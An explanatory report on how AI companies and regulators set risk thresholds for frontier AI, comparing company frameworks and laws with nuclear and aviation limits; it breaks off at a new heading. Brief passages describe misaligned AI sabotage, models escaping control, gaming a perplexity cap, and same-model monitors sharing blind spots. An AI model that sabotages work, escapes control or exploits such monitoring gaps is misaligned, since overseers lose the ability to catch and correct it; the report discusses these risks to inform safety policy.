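# How to set acceptable risk thresholds for AI when benefits and harms are deeply uncertain

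## What a risk threshold is and what deep uncertainty does to it

A risk threshold is a limit that a company or regulator sets in advance on the likelihood and severity of the harm it will accept from an activity. Older industries have used such limits for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites US aviation rules, which allow failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Developers of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability of their time, face a similar judgment whenever they finish a model, but with far less evidence. The benefits may be large but are hard to foresee. The harms may include a small chance of mass death, and experts disagree about how small that chance is.

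One such decision came in April 2026, after the AI company Anthropic had trained Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. Defenders could use that ability to repair software, but criminals could use it to break in. Anthropic could release the model, delay it until better safeguards existed, or withhold it. According to its *System Card* (2026), the company withheld the model from the general public and gave a limited set of partners access for defensive work. Two months later, the company released a model of that class to everyone, with safeguards that hand certain requests on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, according to the Axios article *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

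Anthropic described the dangers in words. It called the catastrophic risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" and judged the risk from novel ones low, "with substantial uncertainty". It also said that its decision to withhold the model did not stem from its safety policy's requirements. A risk threshold in the strict sense would have needed a probability of disaster and a maximum set in advance.

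### Risk, capability and compute

Koessler and colleagues define risk as the combination of the likelihood and the severity of harm, so a one-in-ten chance of a leaked password is a smaller risk than a one-in-a-thousand chance of an epidemic. Some management standards use the word more broadly, for any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) prefer the narrower safety definition for AI, which this report also uses. Under that definition, benefits are not part of risk and are considered later, when someone decides how much risk is worth taking. Ziosi and colleagues also separate inherent risk, the level before any safeguards, from residual risk, the level that remains afterwards. A decision to deploy depends on residual risk, which is why Anthropic could withhold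 one model in April and release another of the same class in June.

Risk itself is hard to measure, so companies and governments often set their limits on something easier. The easiest is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations. A developer can forecast this figure before training begins, but compute only roughly predicts a model's abilities, which in turn only roughly predict the harm it does. Better algorithms also make compute a less reliable proxy over time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours compute thresholds but concedes that technical progress keeps lowering the compute a highly capable system needs. This effect was clear by late 2026. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*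 (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations, the trigger in a former US executive order. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers extra safeguards or a halt. For example, Anthropic sets one at the point where AI compresses two years of research progress into one. Developers check for such abilities with evaluations, which are tests on sample tasks. Capability is a closer indicator of harm than compute, but it doesn't account for how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are or how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that harm was, which can make a threshold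 too strict.

In 2024 the same authors judged evaluation results much less uncertain than risk estimates. That advantage has since shrunk. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at the evaluation group METR reported in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and had become harder to test (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder*, 2026). One cause is that some models keep improving as they use more computation on a task, even well beyond the most they used on any task in training. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that this makes dangerous capabilities much harder to test for. An evaluator with a modest budget may see a model fail at a task that a richer user could get it to complete. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers limits based on another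 measure, pretraining loss, which tracks how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. This measure does not capture what the model learns later, when developers use reinforcement learning to train it to solve problems and write code.

Risk thresholds address the harm directly. For example, one might forbid any release that adds more than a given number of percentage points to the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage. Different dangers can be measured in the same unit, such as expected deaths, so a company can hold biological and cyber risks to the same standard. A risk threshold needs a probability as well as a severity. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults one company policy that defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no probability for any specific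 risk.

The risk threshold is therefore the right instrument in principle, but in practice it has the weakest measurements behind it. Koessler and colleagues propose a compromise in which a company first sets the risk it will accept, then maps the paths from a model's abilities to harm and works out the ability level at which risk would exceed that limit. Reaching that level triggers action. The company uses this capability threshold for daily decisions and the risk threshold to justify it. It still has to estimate risk, because the map from ability to harm depends on that estimate.

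### What a threshold must specify

"One in a million" is not yet a threshold. Koessler and colleagues reviewed practice in several industries, among them aviation, nuclear power, spaceflight and shipping, and drew up a framework of what has to be settled first:

- Type of harm: deaths, injuries and economic losses may each need a limit, and so may deaths by different routes. The narrower the category, the stricter the limit should be, because each category is a smaller share of the total. US launch regulators once applied a limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers, then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together.
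- Period: twelve months fits the business year, but a group that sets out to build a biological weapon may need several years, and a twelve-month limit would miss it.
- Territory: a nuclear regulator can draw a circle around a plant. An AI company serves customers worldwide, so harm anywhere may have to count.
- Causes: at a minimum, the harm must be one that would not have happened without the model. A regulator might count an attack by a malicious user and leave out the hardship of workers whom AI displaces.
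- Total or added risk: where a danger such as cybercrime already exists, the limit usually applies to the increase, in absolute terms. A 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from sharks. Somebody must also fix the baseline, which could be a world without AI or a world with competitors' models in it.

A complete statement of a risk threshold includes many details, as this invented example shows. *Releasing this model must not add more than one in 100,000 to the chance that, within three years, a user's attack anywhere in the world kills 1,000 or more people, compared with a world with only the models now on the market.* Changing any of these details could change whether the same model passes.

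### Individual risk, societal risk and the F/N curve

Regulators often set two limits on the risk of death. One is for individual risk, the chance that a given person is killed, usually per year. The other is for societal risk, the chance that a single event kills many people. Hazards with the same individual risk can differ in societal risk. Suppose 1,000 people live near a plant and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of being killed by it. If the deaths occur one at a time, about one person dies every thousand years. If the only possible accident is an explosion that kills everyone, it happens about once in a million years. Individual risk and expected deaths are the same in both cases, but societal risk is higher in the second.

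Engineers show societal risk on an F/N diagram. The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis gives F, the yearly frequency of events that kill N or more people. Both scales normally rise by factors of ten. An activity's curve never rises from left to right, because every event that kills at least 100 people also kills at least 10. A regulator draws a limit line on the diagram, and an activity fails if its curve is above the line at any point.

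The slope of that line expresses a moral judgment. If a limit allows an event with ten or more deaths once in 10,000 years, and the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, an event with 100 or more deaths may happen once in 100,000 years. If the frequency falls with the square of the number of deaths, as in the Dutch nuclear rule that Koessler and colleagues cite, that event may happen only once in a million years. Choosing the steeper line means judging one disaster with 100 deaths to be worse than ten accidents with ten deaths each.

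For AI, a limit on individual risk alone would be badly misleading. Many regulators accept a yearly risk of death of about one in a million for an individual. A technology with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone on Earth would meet that standard. With a world population of eight billion, its expected toll would be 8,000 deaths a year, all from the rare catastrophe in which everyone dies.

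### Hazard rates

A model stays in use for months or years, so its risk builds up. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over a whole period gives the cumulative hazard, H. To turn H into a probability, cut the period into n short steps. The chance of getting through one step safely is about 1 − H/n, and the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − H/n)^n. As the steps become shorter, this approaches e^(−H), where e is about 2.718. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

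P = 1 − e^(−H).

With a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year, H is 0.12 and P is about 11 percent. P is slightly below 12 percent because the later months matter only if the earlier ones passed safely. Over ten years at the same rate, H is 1.2 and P is about 70 percent. A monthly risk that sounds tolerable can therefore make disaster likely over time if nobody reduces it.

The hazard can change over time. If new safeguards cut it from 0.01 to 0.002 a month halfway through the first year, H is 0.06 + 0.012 = 0.072, and the chance for the year drops to about 7 percent. If the model instead becomes more dangerous as users find new ways to exploit it, both would be higher than under a constant hazard.

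### From risk to deep uncertainty

All of this arithmetic assumes that the hazard is known, which it may not be. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for outcomes whose probabilities nobody can measure. An insurer with fifty years of records on house fires does not know which house will burn next, but it knows roughly how many will. An investor in an industry that does not exist yet has no such records.

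Some theorists represent Knight's uncertainty as a range of probabilities. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) gives the example of someone who puts the chance that a homeowner defaults between 0.1 and 0.3 and declines to narrow it further. Others distrust ranges. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) argues that people often reject probabilities for unsound reasons. If the complaint is that a single number is subjective, the ends of a range are subjective too, and a decision can depend heavily on where they lie. The objection is good, but it shows only that a range needs as much defence as a number, and it does not supply the measurements needed to justify a single number.

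Deep uncertainty is broader than Knight's idea. The research organisation RAND, in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of how a system works, the probabilities, or the value of the outcomes. Disagreement alone is enough, so a regulator can face deep uncertainty when two experts each give a precise probability but their figures differ. People who agree on every fact may also disagree about what a cure or a lost job is worth.

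Frontier AI has trouble on all three counts. There are few past events to learn from, so estimates rely on modelling and expert judgment. For loss of control over an AI system, Ziosi and colleagues note that no relevant historical data exist. The technology also changes so quickly that evidence about one model may be of little use in assessing the next. Adversaries add a third difficulty because they look for whatever the safeguards miss. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence on who might attack, so neither has all the relevant information. It is even debatable whether wider access to a model such as Mythos Preview raises or lowers risk, since it helps both the people who repair software and the people who attack it. The benefits are no easier to measure. Shipping regulators have used company revenue as a proxy for benefit,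 but Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue may not reflect fundamental scientific advances.

Suppose a regulator will accept a 1 percent chance of catastrophe in a model's first year. One group of experts puts the chance at 0.0001 a month, or about 0.12 percent for the year, and would release the model. Another puts it at 0.01 a month, or 11 percent for the year, and would withhold it. Averaging the estimates does not settle the matter, because the result depends on how much weight each group gets, which is what the parties dispute. Under the same 1 percent limit, the model fails with equal weights, which give a 5.7 percent chance, and passes with 95 percent of the weight on the first group, which gives about 0.7 percent.

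A company with a product to sell also has a reason to favour optimistic risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues warn that thresholds may encourage artificially low estimates, even though a limit fixed in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. They would use risk thresholds to inform decisions about AI, but not to determine them, while the estimates remain unreliable.

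Societies have used several other ways to decide how much risk to accept from a technology, and most have a counterpart in the debate over AI. Regulators have set fixed numerical limits, sometimes with a duty to keep reducing risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Economists weigh expected benefits against expected harms. Some rules compare a new system with a baseline, such as human performance or existing tools. Precautionary rules allow protective measures before harm is proven, and staged rules loosen or tighten restrictions as evidence arrives.

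## The thresholds that AI companies and governments use now

AI companies first promised as a group to set thresholds for frontier AI in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records the promise, which 16 companies signed at first and others joined later. Each agreed to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk "intolerable" unless reduced. According to the law firm Freshfields, signatories also made a stronger commitment not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risk below their own thresholds. The UK government says 27 nations agreed at the summit to develop shared thresholds. The thresholds in use today, however, come from individual companies and jurisdictions.

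The signatories could define a threshold by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, as long as somebody could check whether the model had crossed it. A company could therefore keep its promise without naming a probability. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tries to make the task more definite. It advises developers to map the likelihood of each intolerable outcome against its severity and to leave a safety margin for errors in the estimates. Its list of intolerable risks includes large-scale discrimination and economic disruption as well as weapons and cyberattacks. The paper does not set red lines itself, and it argues that a risk estimate for rare or novel disasters may produce a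 very broad range and no clear line.

Raman and colleagues also point out that a capability threshold can contain an unstated tolerance for risk. If a company adds safeguards only once a model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, it accepts whatever danger slightly weaker models pose. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company estimates that danger at one in a thousand or one in a million.

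### Anthropic

In its first safety policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still promised measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". The company dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

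Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, therefore separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It lists four capability thresholds:

- Known chemical and biological weapons: the model significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and use it. Anthropic will keep at least its present protections, which include automatic filters on requests and answers.
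- Novel chemical and biological weapons: the model lets a well-funded team do without the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic will extend the same protections to more uses and send policymakers proposals for early detection.
- Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings: people rely on the system so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic will report on the system's abilities, its tendencies and the company's monitoring.
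- Automated research: AI can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI's contribution to research doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic will log and analyse all critical development work, pursue ambitious security research and submit its findings to outside review.

Cyberattacks are missing from the list, although they were the main danger at issue when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April.

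Current thresholds mostly describe the severity of harm in words. Anthropic describes catastrophic risk as the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and for novel weapons it has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19. Likelihood is defined even more vaguely. For weapons, the company recommends that developers make a strong argument that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm, but it does not define "significantly".

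Anthropic judges overall risk in reports that it publishes every three to six months. Each report must explain whether the benefits of the company's models justify the risks, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. When Anthropic introduced this system, it said the reports would "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the main claims in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, are in words rather than numbers. One is that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims, based on different kinds of evidence, rate it "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Without numbers, it is hard to check whether these add up to "very unlikely", because that depends on how strong each piece of evidence is and how far they overlap.

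Anthropic sets its capability thresholds in advance but decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable after it has seen the results. In standard risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organisation instead sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it analyses any particular risk.

Anthropic has found the threshold for automated research hard to define, and revised it in April and July 2026. A year at double pace packs in two years' progress, so if a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a double-pace year multiplies it by 81. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports METR's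 calculation that Anthropic's private figures implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. Most of the relevant researchers at Anthropic and METR leaned towards thinking that the models had not yet crossed the threshold.

On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had now met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A forecast gives earlier warning than a measurement but is harder for outsiders to check. Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing the forecasts.

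Meeting this threshold commits Anthropic to delaying its work in only two situations: when it has a clear lead over every rival, or when it has strong evidence that all rivals with comparable models have contained the risk and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. It may still pause in other cases. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

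### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A "High" model makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. A "Critical" model opens an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have those safeguards during development.

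The word "sufficiently" takes the place of the maximum probability that a risk threshold would state. The two companies also disagree on where a given danger begins. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace of progress. OpenAI reaches its Critical level for self-improvement when a model can do the work of a superhuman research scientist, or when, for several months in a row, a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

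OpenAI had to apply the Critical level in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. At that level, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not written that standard in 2025, so it had to define adequate protection when the model already existed. Later that month, OpenAI was rewriting the framework and had added monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 percent, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first Critical model and described stronger safeguards for its release.

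The threshold prompted OpenAI to act before release. But the company itself set the level, wrote the standard and judged whether Astra met it. Fortune (2025) also reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

Version 3 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses thresholds called critical capability levels. A model reaches the level for biological weapons if it helps actors with low or medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". This wording comes close to a risk threshold, because expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, but DeepMind gives no number for either. When a model reaches the level, the company makes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body must approve it before general release.

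### The European code and the American state laws

Company frameworks came first, and GovAI describes them as a foundation for the laws that followed. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, clearly draws on them. A signatory must examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, it estimates the probability and severity of harm, then compares the result with acceptance criteria it wrote itself. These are normally capability tiers with a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must not put the model on the market, and it may have to restrict or withdraw a model already on the market.

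The code therefore goes further than the company frameworks by requiring an estimate of likelihood. But the estimate may be qualitative, and European regulators have set no maximum acceptable likelihood, so two signatories could reach the same estimate for the same kind of model and lawfully make opposite decisions.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that includes the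 thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. The state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation.

California's figures determine which dangers a company must address, but do not limit how much risk it may accept from them. A developer could judge a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe acceptable, publish a framework that allows it and still comply. The act covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

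New York's legislature at first went further. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 set the cut-off at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and barred large developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. This limited risk itself, although courts would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant. By the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she and the legislature had agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law.

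The legal thresholds are far lower than OpenAI's. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is about 40 times California's in casualties and 200 times in dollars. Companies handle this difference by keeping separate documents. Anthropic excludes California's definition from its scaling policy and covers it in a compliance framework. OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* for the Californian and European rules in May.

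### Proposals before the US Congress

Three major federal proposals were under consideration in early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Companies now decide for themselves whether to hold a model back. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

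Anthropic had circulated a draft bill of its own, which Politico published in October. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act and doubts that it was better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. The draft would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

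That test is hard to meet because it concerns timing as well as likelihood. A 0.5 percent monthly chance of catastrophe might never look imminent, yet it adds up to nearly 6 percent over a year. Amodei (2026) later outlined broader legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole.

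### A cap on perplexity

On 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits on how far their systems may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring this with perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

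To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a text of N words or word fragments and notes the probability, p, that it assigned to each one before seeing it. The average loss is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

and perplexity is e^L. Suppose a model gives a probability of 1/2 to half of the words and 1/8 to the rest. Its perplexity is 4, so on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would score 1. A cap would set a floor under this figure, since lower perplexity means better prediction.

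The measure is practical because it is a single number that a developer can calculate before the later stages of training. It also changes smoothly as models improve, whereas a test of dangerous skills may show nothing until a model suddenly passes.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures on the measure four days later and offered to collaborate, but he raised three objections. Perplexity, like the pretraining loss it is calculated from, misses the skills that reinforcement learning adds later. It is also easy to game. For example, a developer could leave material similar to the test text out of training, so that the model scores worse than its real ability warrants. Finally, a cap on one stage of training would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the cap would not cover.

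The last objection is the most serious, because a limit that shifts effort towards abilities it doesn't measure could make a model's danger harder to judge. Even if the measure were perfect, someone would still have to decide which score is too dangerous, and why, because perplexity measures neither the severity of harm nor its likelihood.

### Severity and likelihood compared

No company framework or law in the table below states a maximum probability of catastrophe. OpenAI, California and New York's legislature use figures to define severity, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the European code rely mainly on descriptions.

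A severity cut-off that ignores probability can also direct attention to the risk with the lower expected harm. If one model has a one-in-a-million chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people, and another has a one-in-ten chance of an accident that kills 40, the expected toll is 0.01 deaths for the first and 4 for the second. Yet only the first accident is large enough to exceed California's casualty figure.

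Amodei rejects the idea that AI development has fixed odds of disaster, because the danger depends on how carefully companies build and govern their systems. This is a good reason to distrust a single probability for AI in general. It has less force against a threshold for a particular release, where the developer can estimate the risk that remains with specified safeguards in place and revise the estimate when those safeguards change. Raman and colleagues' objection that an honest estimate may be a very wide range is harder to answer.

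| Document | Who sets the threshold | Severity cut-off | Likelihood stated | Whether benefits count | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Each company | "Severe", no figure | No | Left to the company | Some risks are intolerable unless reduced |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | The company | Described in words; COVID-19 as the comparison for novel weapons | In words: "significantly more likely" | Yes, in each risk report | One company's pause could leave less careful rivals in front |
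| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | The company | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | In words: "sufficiently minimize" | Named as an aim | Safeguards should allow beneficial use |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 (2025) | The company | "Severe scale", no figure | No figure, though the trigger is "expected harm" | Named as an aim | A safety case for each release |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Each signatory, under EU oversight | No figure for acceptance | The company must estimate it; no maximum | Left to the company's criteria | The company must justify its own criteria |
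| California, SB 53 (2025) | The state defines the harm; companies set thresholds | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion | In words: "foreseeable and material" | Not in the definition | Public disclosure holds companies to their own rules |
| New York, RAISE Act as first passed (2025) | The legislature | 100 dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion | In words: "unreasonable risk" | Not in the definition | Developers should not release models that create such a risk |

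## Fixed limits taken from nuclear power, aviation and chemicals

Regulators of reactors, aircraft and chemical plants set a numerical limit on the probability of disaster they will accept, which none of the AI frameworks and laws above do. Anyone can read a published limit, and a company cannot adjust it after seeing its own test results. A limit on individual risk also protects each person, however much other people gain. Even if a power station brought cheap electricity to a million homes, its owner could not expose the fifty families next door to a one-in-a-hundred chance of death each year.

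Fixed limits leave engineers free to choose how to meet them. Koessler and colleagues consider this an advantage for a technology that changes as fast as AI, because a rule that prescribes particular safeguards may soon be out of date. But the regulator has to check each company's risk estimate and may have to produce a second one. Limits can also be stricter for people who need more protection. For example, American oil and gas facilities face lower risk limits around schools, hospitals and prisons.

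The Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020), a review of limits from many countries, gives another reason to prefer fixed limits to economic analysis. If approval depends on costs and benefits, a change in the economy could make an approved activity unfavourable. The review also concedes that no mathematical model can determine whether a risk is acceptable. People have to judge that, so it matters how they chose today's limits.

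### Where the numbers came from

Koessler and colleagues found three ways of choosing a limit: studying the risks people already take, copying another industry's limit, and weighing costs against benefits. Most regulators seem to have copied, which may be why the same limit on individual risk, one in a million per year, appears in so many fields.

The best-known attempt to derive a limit from behaviour came from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project and on commercial nuclear power before he became dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles. Starr, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (first published in 1969), argued that society had reached acceptable balances between a technology's benefits and its accidental deaths by trial, error and correction. Accident statistics should therefore reveal what people accept, an approach now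 called revealed preference. He estimated the risks and benefits of various activities and reached three tentative conclusions:

- People accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.
- Acceptable risk rises with about the third power of the benefit, so doubling the benefit multiplies the acceptable risk by eight.
- People seem to use the death rate from disease as a yardstick for other risks.

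Starr applied the same reasoning to nuclear power. He counted about four deaths a year for each conventional power station of a million kilowatts and used that as a standard for nuclear plants. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) quotes his proposed ceiling for nuclear risk of 100 deaths a year per million people, or 1 in 10,000 for each person, which he considered equal to the normal risks of routine living.

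The formulas did not hold up when Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to Starr's own data. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the 1.8th power of benefit, so doubling the benefit multiplied the risk by about 3.5. For involuntary ones, it rose with roughly the sixth power, so doubling the benefit multiplied the risk by about 64. Lines with such different slopes cross, so a constant factor of 1,000 cannot separate them. Starr's involuntary curve also had only four points, and he had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because he had no figure for its benefit.

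The benefit figures also depended heavily on how they were estimated. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per person, based on how much national income might fall without it. Otway and Cohen used the industry's output instead and got about $100. If acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, that tenfold difference changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000. They noted that Starr had properly qualified his results, but worried that others were treating the formulas almost as laws of behaviour.

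A deeper objection is that accident records show what risks people put up with, which may not be what they would choose. In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants generally considered current risks too high, and their ratings showed little systematic relationship between current risk and benefit. However, the levels of risk they said would be acceptable did rise with benefit. Members of one organisation do not represent a whole country, but their answers undermine Starr's assumption that people have accepted the risks they live with.

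Starr's broader point about voluntary risk has held up better. American launch rules allow a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch for the most exposed worker but only 1 in a million for the most exposed member of the public, according to Zamalloa-Chion (2025), in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk*. For AI, this suggests a stricter limit on harm to bystanders than on harm to users who chose the product. Starr's method is poorly suited to AI because it relies on trial and error to find an acceptable balance, which works only if society survives the errors.

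### Reactors, ALARP and aircraft

In 1983, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission instead decided that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to the lives of people nearby. It counted the added risk of sudden death as insignificant if it was at most 0.1 percent of the risk people already faced from other accidents. That existing risk was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the goal for reactor accidents was at most 5 in 10 million a year.

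Engineers can estimate how often a reactor's core will be damaged more easily than they can estimate deaths near a plant, so the commission also set an objective that severe core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. At exactly that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would have one such accident per century on average. Core damage does not always harm the public. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* describes the figure as something operators must demonstrate, but the Federal Railroad Administration review calls it an objective, not a requirement. Finland and France impose a binding limit of once in 100,000 years.

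Britain divides risk into three bands. For a member of the public, a yearly risk of death from a nuclear plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between these levels, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than its benefit is worth. The duty also applies in the lowest band, but regulators would not usually ask for more measures there. The principle comes from a 1949 court case about a coal mine and from the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974.

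Suppose 1,000 people live near a plant and each faces a yearly risk of death from it of 1 in 20,000. A new safety system would reduce this to 1 in 50,000, preventing 0.03 deaths a year, or 0.9 over thirty years. If each death prevented is worth £2 million, the benefit is £1.8 million. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject a system costing £3 million, but ALARP would probably require it, because £3 million is not grossly more than £1.8 million. British law does not define what multiple counts as gross. Critics cited by Koessler and colleagues call the principle vague and say it encourages excessive caution and holds back innovation.

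An advantage of ALARP for AI is that a regulator can use it without knowing the total risk. Estimating the chance of catastrophe is often harder than telling that a safeguard would help and what it would cost. For example, a regulator could ask whether the 20 percent computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring is grossly disproportionate to the danger it removes. The regulator would still need a rough estimate of that danger, but an error of a factor of two or three might not change the answer.

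Aviation regulators set lower frequency limits for more severe failures. In the American figures that Zamalloa-Chion lists, a failure that slightly increases the crew's workload may happen as often as once in 1,000 flight-hours. One that could seriously injure or kill a few passengers must be rarer than once in 10 million, and one that would normally destroy the aircraft must be rarer than once in a billion.

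A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight, so no manufacturer can prove compliance by flying a prototype. Engineers instead combine the failure rates of parts. If an aircraft has two control systems that fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which meets the limit. But if 1 percent of failures have a cause that disables both systems, the aircraft will lose control about once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the limit.

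That second calculation matters for AI because a company may use one copy of a model to do a task and another to check the work. Both copies have the same training and may make the same mistakes, so multiplying their error rates could make the pair look much safer than it is.

### How far the limits diverge

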